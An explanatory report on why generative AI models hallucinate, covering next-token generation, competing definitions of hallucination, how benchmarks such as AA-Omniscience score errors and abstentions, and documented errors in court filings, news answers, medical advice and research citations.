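# Why generative AI gets facts wrong, and how well its users and developers understand it

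## What is a hallucination, and how does a chatbot produce its answers?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. Much of what they write is correct, but some is false, and the false parts usually read just like the true ones. Researchers call such a falsehood a hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from Georgia Tech and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 11 May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading openly released model of the time, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

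None of the three replies contained any sign that it was a guess, and the words "if you know" had no visible effect. The way a chatbot writes helps explain both.

### One token at a time

Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are common strings of characters, either whole words or pieces of words. The name DEEPSEEK, for instance, may reach a model as D, EEP, SEE and K. The model then uses the whole sequence so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *ChatGPT is not bullshit* (Routledge, 2025), the most probable next word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is "Juliet".

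A separate rule then picks one token. The simplest rule always takes the most probable. Other rules draw at random, weighted by the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often the less likely tokens get through. The chosen token joins the end of the sequence, the model computes a fresh set of probabilities, and the loop runs until the answer is complete. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with one factor for each token given everything before it:

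p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

If the model's training text never mentioned the birthday, or mentioned it only once, the model can still produce two digits, a hyphen and two more digits, because it was trained on many dates in that format. No date stands out as the most likely, so the probability is spread across many dates and the model picks one at random, probably a different one each time. The reader sees only the result, such as "15-06", which looks the same on the screen as a date that had a 99% chance of being picked.

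No step in this loop checks the result against a record of facts. The model stores what it learned from its training text in its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during ordinary use. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes the weights as a lossy compression of that text, which is very different from a table of stored answers.

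Lin thinks that explaining a chatbot's errors by calling it "just autocomplete" confuses the training task with the finished product. In one genomics test, a model that could query scientific databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although all of them were predicting next tokens. Kalai and colleagues also reject this explanation, because people produce one word at a time too. They attribute the errors to fitting a model to a body of text, regardless of the order in which it produces words.

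Many current models write out some working before they answer. The same loop produces the working, but every later token then depends on it as well as on the question, which can make a hard problem easier. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 7. Counting letters is hard for these models because they receive text as tokens, not as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word, checked each letter and correctly counted one D.

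A model cannot recover a birthday that was never in its training text by spelling things out, but retrieval might supply it. In retrieval, software runs a web search or queries a database and adds the text it finds to the sequence the model works from. If the results include a page with the right date, that date becomes a likely continuation. The model still produces its answer through the same loop, however. The search may find nothing useful, which leaves the model with only its weights, and the model can also misreport a page it has been given.

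### From base model to assistant

The probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the weights slightly so that the tokens that actually came next would have been more probable. The model sees only examples of fluent language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's public summary of the paper, stresses that nobody labels the sentences true or false.

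The result is a base model. When given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it tends to supply a date, because dates usually follow such words. It may respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of questions with good answers, collect human ratings of its replies, and run automatic checks that reward some outputs over others. After this, the model answers the same question. Post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin warns against picturing it as a filter added to an unchanged model.

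One thing post-training can teach is abstention, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstentions matter a good deal when one reads test scores. OpenAI gives these results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test made up of short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

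The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, but it also gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI treats the "wrong" column as the rate of hallucination. As a share of only the questions each model failed to answer correctly, wrong answers make up 33% for the newer model and 99% for o4-mini. A "hallucination rate" therefore means little unless the reader knows which questions it is a share of.

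Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days that had a 70% forecast. A well-calibrated guess can still be uninformative. Someone who gives every day of the year an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated but can't tell you the date. Base models tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model's probabilities track its success rate closely and that the fit worsens after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. But these probabilities are internal to the model, so a base model can spread them correctly over all the possible birthdays and still print a single date with no sign of doubt.

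### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. This definition excludes gibberish, abstentions, openly hedged guesses and fiction the user asked for. A fabrication is a hallucination about something that does not exist.

The wrong birthdays were hallucinations but not fabrications, since Kalai does have a birthday. When the same researchers asked for the title of his dissertation, however, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Meta's Llama each gave a different wrong title. Newer models did no better on an obscure abbreviation. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) describes asking GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. The three replies were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", an investment fund supposedly listed in New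 York, and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.

Researchers define hallucination in different ways. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, reviewed the definitions in published papers and found no consistent one. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. All but one agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from expressed uncertainty, and four had made that distinction in their own work.

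Part of the confusion comes from early research on tasks such as summarising, where output was judged by its faithfulness to a supplied document. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (Šekrst, 2026) gives the usual examples. In one, an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019, but the summary gives 2021. This error is called "intrinsic" because it contradicts the document, and anyone with the article can catch it. In the other, the summary adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions. Such an "extrinsic" addition may be true, but the article can't be used to check it. Under the faithfulness standard it counts as a hallucination either way, while under the definition above it counts only if it is false. When a user supplies no document, as with the birthday question, the answer can only be judged against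 facts about the world.

A model can also repeat a falsehood from its training data, since large text collections contain conspiracy theories, popular misconceptions and plain mistakes. The result is still a hallucination, but it has a different cause and often a different pattern. A learned misconception tends to come back the same each time, unlike the birthday, which changed with every request. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve the word "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random draw. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one.

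Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for something close to the reverse, although Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. They put each question to a model in up to 30 paraphrases, with varied instructions and sampling settings. If the model answers any version correctly, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". The name comes from people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know that it was Noah. If the model never answers correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. By this test, the sotorasib mistake is a semantic illusion.

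In their tests of two small open models, 62% of the errors were illusions and 36% were confabulations. When one of the instructions invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. So a simple invitation can prevent some confident errors, though it did not stop DeepSeek-V3 from giving wrong birthdays. The results on illusions call for more caution, because the model corrected the typical illusion in only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, and some of those correct answers could be lucky guesses rather than knowledge that the first wording had failed to bring out.

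Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception with no outside stimulus, and language models perceive nothing. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, therefore prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for producing false details without recognising them as false. Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, add that this term is more considerate towards people with mental disorders, though Maleki and colleagues note that it has clinical associations too. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), chatbots resemble patients in outward behaviour but not in mechanism. A group at the University of Glasgow prefers "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech indifferent to truth. They argue that a next-word predictor has no concern for truth even when it is right. Routledge replies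 that Frankfurt's bullshitter has an ulterior motive, which a chatbot lacks, and that a model can track truth indirectly, much as a compass helps a walker find north by following a magnetic field. This second point seems right for questions about Romeo and Juliet, where the training text is plentiful and correct, but much less so for an obscure birthday. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the metaphor needs care but keep "hallucination" because its wide use reflects a real and important phenomenon.

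### Two kinds of understanding

Developers know a great deal about how a chatbot was built, which is one kind of understanding. They wrote the training program, chose the text and the rewards, and can describe exactly the loop that generates each token. OpenAI goes further and says it understands the statistical mechanisms through which hallucinations arise.

Knowing why a model gave a particular answer is harder. With an open model like DeepSeek-V3, an engineer can read the probability of each token and calculate how likely "15-06" was, but that doesn't explain why the model's roughly 600 billion weights produced that probability. Šekrst writes that researchers still lack clear insight into why specific hallucinations emerge. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim, just as a doctor can know what causes a disease without knowing why one patient caught it. Disputes over whether AI companies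 understand their own models often depend on whether a speaker means the general causes of hallucination or the reasons for a particular answer.

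## How often do current models get facts wrong in tests?

On AA-Omniscience, a hard test of specialist knowledge, two of the leading models of November 2026 gave wrong answers to about 22% and about 2% of the questions, yet their overall scores were almost identical. The company Artificial Analysis has run the test on new models since November 2025. The scoring separates how much a model knows from how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

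### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. Each question has a short, exact answer, such as a name, a date or a number, that the researchers expect only an expert to know.

An automated agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded the weak ones. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases do, so the agent narrowed it to a 2020 decision of the Privy Council, a British court of appeal. The agent discarded a question about when the documentation for Python 3.13 was last modified, because the answer depends on having seen one page. The researchers also tested the questions on models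 from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

During the test, a model has no web search, documents or other tools, so it can only use what is in its weights. This differs from most everyday use, where many chatbots can search. Artificial Analysis defends the restriction in its launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), arguing that a model needs some knowledge to search well. For example, a model that has no knowledge of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software, may search for "Multi Client Persistence" when a user asks about MCP.

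Under the instructions, the model should answer only if it is confident, and abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then grades each reply. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. The grader would mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replied that it wasn't certain without checking a table, the grader would mark the question as not attempted.

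Artificial Analysis computes three measures from these four labels:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The net score runs from −100 to 100. Each wrong answer cancels out a right one, so a model with equal numbers of each gets 0, and abstentions don't change the score. Most other tests give zero for both errors and abstentions, which encourages guessing. Partly correct answers count as neither right nor wrong in the net score, so a model can do slightly better on this test by being vague.

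### Two models with the same score

The current version of the test has a different set of 3,000 questions. The table compares Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, using the November 2026 figures from Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rows below the first two are calculated from those two.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.4% | 48.3% |
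| Hallucination rate | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 22.1% | 2.2% |
| Abstentions and partly correct answers | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |

Fable 5.1 answered 68.4% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 22.1%, which is 70.0% of the questions it didn't get right. Argon answered only 48.3% correctly but gave wrong answers to just 2.2%, which is 4.3% of the questions it didn't get right. Subtracting the percentage wrong from the percentage correct gives net scores of 46.3 for Fable 5.1 and 46.1 for Argon. The 0.2-point gap isn't meaningful, since a different choice of 3,000 questions could easily move either score by a point or more.

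On a hundred questions of this kind, Fable 5.1 would give about 68 right answers and 22 wrong ones. Argon would give 48 right answers, two wrong ones and about 50 replies that help only partly or not at all. Excluding partly correct answers, about 76% of Fable 5.1's definite answers are right, compared with about 96% of Argon's.

Which model is more useful depends on how much harm an error would do. A lawyer trying to recall the name of a case, who will look it up anyway, gets more from Fable 5.1. Someone who intends to act on the answer without checking it is much safer with Argon. The net score gives errors and correct answers equal weight, and the tie depends on that choice. If errors had twice the weight, Argon would lead by 43.9 to 24.2. If they had half the weight, Fable 5.1 would lead by 57.3 to 47.2.

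Artificial Analysis uses another weighting when it combines AA-Omniscience with eight other tests into an overall ranking. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the weight in that ranking to accuracy and 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. Argon earns 9.6 of these 15 points and Fable 5.1 earns 8.3.

A model can also answer more questions without making many more mistakes. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score on the current board, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and about 5% wrongly. Per hundred questions, it gave roughly ten more right answers than Argon and two or three more wrong ones.

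The hallucination rate alone is a poor guide to how many errors a user will meet, because it leaves out every question the model got right. At the 2025 launch, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions wrongly. That is the same share as Fable 5.1, whose rate was 70%. The two models faced different question sets, so this doesn't show that they are equally reliable.

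A model that abstained every time would have a rate of zero. A very small model called MiniCPM5-1B came close to this on the old question set, where it had the lowest rate Artificial Analysis recorded, 1%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reasonably interprets a high rate as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance. Similarly, a low rate doesn't show that a model is knowledgeable.

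### A year of results

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models for the launch in November 2025. Only Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 had net scores above zero, and Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 4.8. A model that abstained from every question would have come fourth, which the researchers acknowledge is a weakness of the measure.

The models with the highest accuracy were not the most reliable. Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%, so about half of all GPT-5's responses were wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus had slightly lower accuracy, 36%, but ranked first because it guessed less, with a hallucination rate of 48%. General ability was also a poor guide to reliability, as Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B beat several models that rank above it on broader tests.

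The top model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. An overall score can therefore hide a model's strengths and weaknesses in the subjects that matter most to a particular user.

Scores then rose quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place later in 2025 even though its hallucination rate was 88%, as high as its predecessor's. It answered more questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was no more likely to say so. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 40. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%, and that its accuracy was four points higher. By the time Artificial Analysis replaced the original questions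 in October, the best net score on them was 44.

The rise from 4.8 to 44 is the fairest measure of the year's progress because both scores come from the original test, but the comparison is imperfect. Artificial Analysis had published 600 of the 6,000 questions, so developers could have used them in training, deliberately or not. The company also changed the automatic grader during the year.

The score of 4.8 is not comparable with Gemini 4 Carbon's current 54, because Artificial Analysis changed the questions for version 1.1. It removed those that had become too easy, dropped the 600 published ones, added new ones and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower as a result, although they have not become worse. The order of the leaders also changed, so a lead of a point or two is too small to choose a model by. GPT-6 Astra was one point ahead of Fable 5.1 on the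 old questions, but on the new ones Fable 5.1 is third and GPT-6 Astra is not in the top three.

Newer models do not always abstain more. Anthropic found that, when answering questions without tools, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards, which helps explain why Fable 5.1 makes so many errors for a model that knows so much.

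The figures above also leave out the newest releases. Anthropic announced its next version on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. Neither release is among the top three on any of the board's three measures, possibly only because Artificial Analysis had not yet tested them.

### What the scores can and can't support

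The first limit is that the test questions are hard. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models find difficult and removed the ones those models had mastered, so a score of 22% wrong does not mean that Fable 5.1 gets 22% of everyday questions wrong. Jackson and colleagues warn against applying their groupings of reliable and unreliable models to easier or harder question sets. The error rate should be much lower on common knowledge and could be higher on subjects even more obscure than those tested.

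The grader is another source of error. It has to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and whether an imprecise answer is partly correct or wrong. For the original test, Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three alternatives did. The current grader is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so a model from one of the competing companies grades all the companies' models. This is a reason for people to check the grades regularly, though it isn't evidence of bias. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed graders across its tests in August, most models moved by less than a point in its overall ranking and one rose by 2.7. The effect on a single test could be larger.

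The corrections in version 1.1 imply that some reference answers in the original set were wrong. On those questions, even a good grader could have marked a true answer as a hallucination.

Claude Fable's safeguards can pass a flagged question to a less capable Claude model, which answers instead. With Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's tests, mostly on scientific questions. The published score therefore reflects a combination of models. It fairly describes what a customer gets, but is less useful for learning how accurate Fable is on its own.

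Leaked questions can inflate scores as well. Artificial Analysis publishes a sample of the new questions and keeps the rest private. When version 1.1 came out, the scores of 86 models on the two parts were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991), with an average difference of 0.2 points. This shows that the published sample is representative. The match at release doesn't rule out later leaks, but if models start doing much better on the public questions than on the private ones, they have probably trained on the public ones.

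### Why other tests give different answers

SimpleQA Verified is the test most similar to AA-Omniscience. Researchers at Google made it in 2025 by removing duplicates and questions with unreliable answers from OpenAI's SimpleQA, which left 1,000 questions. It also tests recall of short facts without tools, but its main score is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of accuracy on all questions and accuracy on the questions the model attempted. If this formula were applied to the AA-Omniscience results, again leaving partly correct answers out of the attempts, Fable 5.1 would get about 72 and Argon about 64. Fable 5.1 would clearly win on the same replies that tied it with Argon on AA-Omniscience, despite making ten times as many errors.

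FACTS, a broader set of tests from Google, has four parts: answering from memory, answering with web search, answering questions about images, and answering only from a supplied document. The overall score is the average of the four. No model reached 70% when FACTS launched in December 2025. Two models with the same average may fail for different reasons, such as poor recall of facts in one and misread images in the other.

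The company Vectara runs a narrower test, in which a model must summarise a document using only what the document says. A detection program then looks for statements that the document doesn't support. This is the faithfulness standard from early research on summarising, so even a true fact added from memory counts against the model. Vectara switched to longer and harder documents in late 2025, and several of the strongest reasoning models of the time had hallucination rates above 10%. A model like Argon, which often abstains when it doesn't know a fact, has no obvious advantage in this test, since the document contains all the facts it needs.

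*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to a real conversation. It has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with follow-up turns, and requires the model to cite sources for its claims. The grader looks up the sources and checks whether they exist and support what the model wrote. This can catch a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support, which a test of short answers would miss. The best system at its release, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still got about 30% wrong by this standard. Long answers contain many claims, any of which can fail, and a mistake early in a conversation can carry over into later replies.

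Some newer tests check for hallucination as one of many possible faults in a longer piece of work. In Artificial Analysis' version of a legal test by the company Harvey, models write legal documents from a set of source files. A document that contains a significant hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a law firm would judge the work than scoring the percentage of correct facts, because a single invented clause can ruin an otherwise good contract.

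These tests differ in what the model may consult, what counts as an error, and whether errors are counted per question, per summary or per individual claim, so their percentages can't be averaged into one hallucination rate. A company that quotes only its best result can make almost any model look reliable. Models are best compared on the same test, preferably the one most like the intended use.

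### One correct answer or a reliable one

A model that answers a question correctly once may still get it wrong the next time. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time and its errors were independent, it would get three tries in a row right 91% of the time and ten in a row 74%. For anyone who uses a model for the same kind of task all day, the chance of an unbroken run matters more than its accuracy on a single try.

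AA-Omniscience doesn't measure this kind of consistency, because it asks each question only once. Jackson and colleagues justify the single run by showing that the net scores of a sample of models hardly changed over ten repetitions. But a model's score can stay the same even when its answers change, for example if it gets one question right and another wrong in one run and does the reverse in the next.

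## What errors have been found in real use?

Unlike answers in a test, most answers in everyday use go unchecked, so the known errors are mainly ones that somebody had a reason to look for. Courts have the best record of these errors, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases that a filing cites, and judges describe what they found in written decisions.

### Invented cases in court

The first well-known example is Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in a federal court in New York. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and handed in supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined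 the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, both for citing the false cases and for defending them.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, collects such decisions in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. A case normally qualifies only if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. In one entry, from two months before the Mata ruling, Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a submission written partly by ChatGPT.

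On 10 October 2026 the database contained 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were from the United States. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the downloadable file two days later and found that 885 of the US entries (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a separate count for the UK, found a similar pattern. His *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* lists at least 38 decisions, 21 involving people without a lawyer and 10 involving lawyers. These figures don't show which group is more careless, since nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI.

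Only 116 of the 587 US entries for lawyers record a professional sanction, and some entries record no more than a warning.

Most of the errors are fabrications. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes the company LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. In 53% of them the cited case didn't exist, in 26% the case was real but the filing misdescribed it, and in 20% the filing attributed words to a judge that aren't in the decision. The true share of misdescriptions may be higher, because anyone can detect an invented case by searching for its name, but catching a misdescription requires reading the decision and comparing it with the filing.

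Asking the chatbot to correct its own draft does not replace that reading. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a Louisiana lawyer who had Claude write a brief. A law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in the first draft, so the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

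The database can't show which chatbots are the worst, because 466 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool or only imply it. ChatGPT accounts for about half of the 117 entries that name a tool, but it is also one of the most widely used. About 30 to 40 entries name a product sold specifically to lawyers, so paying for a specialised tool doesn't remove the need to check its output.

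### Are the court cases becoming more common?

Judges are certainly dealing with more of them. The database had 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and Charlotin had added just over 30 of those that month, or about one a day. Between 17 May and 10 October 2026 it grew by 729 cases, or five a day. Legal Reader reports 526 US cases for all of 2025, about 44 a month, and 574 for the first half of 2026, about 96 a month.

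The rate of growth may since have levelled off. The US total rose from 1,116 in June to 1,492 on 10 October, or roughly 100 a month, close to the pace of the first half of the year. For US lawyers alone, however, there were already 361 entries for 2026, well above the 207 for 2025.

Any recent plateau in the number of cases is hard to trust because cases are recorded late. A judge may rule on a brief months after a lawyer filed it, and Charlotin may learn of the ruling later still. Counts for the latest months therefore tend to be too low. The delay also means that many of the 2026 cases involve models from 2025.

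However, some of the increase in the count must come from people finding errors that they would once have missed. Judges today are more likely to suspect a chatbot when they read an unfamiliar citation, which in 2023 they might have assumed was a typing error. Charlotin's database is well known and relies partly on tips, so more rulings now reach it, and Charlotin has built a tool that checks references automatically.

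Wider use can also raise the number of cases even if the models improve. Suppose people use AI for three times as many filings as before, but the share of those filings that leads to a ruling about false citations falls by half. The number of cases would still rise by 50%. To calculate a rate, we would need the total number of filings prepared with AI, including those with no errors or with errors nobody noticed, and no one has that figure. The database is good evidence that the problem is widespread and that courts see more of it than they did a year ago, but it can't show how likely a particular AI-assisted brief is to be wrong.

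### Answers about the news

Studies of news questions do produce error rates, because the researchers choose the questions in advance and check every reply. One of the largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. All four assistants could search the web. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?", and the organisers did not select them for difficulty. Journalists rated 2,709 replies without knowing which assistant had produced them.

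They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the replies. That figure includes faults in sourcing and context as well as factual errors, so it is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of replies. Some gave no source, while others linked to a page that didn't support the claim. In 14% of replies, context that a reader needed was missing. The closest figure to a hallucination rate is the 20% of replies with significant accuracy problems, meaning errors in facts or quotations that could materially mislead a reader.

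The ranking of the assistants also depends on the measure. Gemini had a significant problem of some kind in 76% of its replies, about twice the share of any other assistant, mostly because of its sourcing. All four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18% to 22%.

Many of the mistakes came from old information. Pope Francis had died in April 2025, but ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told at least one broadcaster in late May that he was still pope. Copilot did so in a reply that also gave the date of his death. Other errors were fabrications. When the BBC asked why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike, Perplexity quoted the city council in words that appear in none of its sources and seem to be invented. Of the 1,053 replies that contained direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with the quotations. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113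 questions, a total which included extra questions that some broadcasters had added.

The 45% depends heavily on the questions. Not counting sourcing problems, 48% of the replies about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which most people wouldn't do. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since chatbots compete with them for audiences. Their journalists weren't told which assistant wrote each reply, which prevents favouritism, but they could still have judged all the assistants harshly.

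The BBC had run a similar study in December 2024, and its own results improved between the two rounds. The share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. The samples were small (362 and 237 replies), and the later questions were less likely to concern developing stories, so part of the improvement may come from easier questions. Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* that a Polish repetition of the international study gave similar results.

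All these figures describe models that the companies have since replaced. More recent tests are more favourable, though they measure different things. In the summer of 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, wrote 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots corrected the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. They left false claims unchallenged less often than ordinary search engines did, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. This comparison is useful because people who stop using a chatbot will usually turn to a search engine, which also makes mistakes.

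To test whether chatbots' answers stay the same over time, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the answers to many of the questions were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the most sensitive ones. But the same chatbot could be right one day and wrong the next. On some days, several chatbots correctly said that England last won a major football trophy in 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but on other days they said 2022.

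TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* gives two more of Full Fact's examples. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini made a less obvious mistake when asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. It took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July to get 12,210, which wrongly includes the people who arrived on 1 August. Both official figures are real, so a reader who only confirmed them would miss the mistake.

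In a separate trial, reporters at Full Fact asked chatbots about claims they were already investigating, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Several chatbots described AI-generated images as real photographs. The figure of 39 is only a count, and it is weak evidence of how chatbots handle ordinary questions because the trial concentrated on viral claims.

### Medical answers

In a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how chatbots perform when members of the public use them for medical advice. They asked participants to decide what to do about a medical scenario as if it had happened to them at home. The chatbots gave several kinds of misleading and incorrect information, and the researchers concluded that none of the models was ready for direct use in patient care, according to misaligned bits' *Bad For Your Health*, a newsletter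 that summarises the paper. Real patients may leave out a symptom or misunderstand a reply, which can't happen when researchers give the model a complete case themselves.

*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (2026) tested five systems on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the urethra. To measure fabrication directly, two reviewers tried to find every source the systems cited.

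| | Citations | Verifiable | Fabricated | Vague mention of a guideline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | 47 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 | 8% | 0% | 85% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 33 | 15% | 15% | 64% |
| Zhipu Qingyan | 17 | 0% | 24% | 59% |
| DeepSeek | 39 | 10% | 33% | 51% |

The reviewers could verify every citation from OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. Gemini also invented none, but mainly because it rarely cited anything specific. A parent checking its advice could have fully traced only three of its 40 citations. The numbers are small and the subject is narrow, so the ranking may not hold for other medical questions.

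Both studies give rates under controlled conditions, so they don't show how many patients have received wrong advice from a chatbot or been harmed by following it. Such errors are harder to discover than false citations in court, because patients have no equivalent of an opposing lawyer to check the answer, and an illness can get worse for many reasons besides bad advice.

### Invented references in research papers

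Researchers can check a whole body of published work, including papers that nobody suspected of errors, which they can't do with court records or medical conversations. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

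Zhao and colleagues searched for the title of each reference in large academic databases and then in Google Scholar. Some real references fail to match because the title contains a mistake or the work is obscure. The researchers therefore measured the share that failed to match before chatbots became common, and treated only the later increase above that level as hallucination. They did not label individual references as invented.

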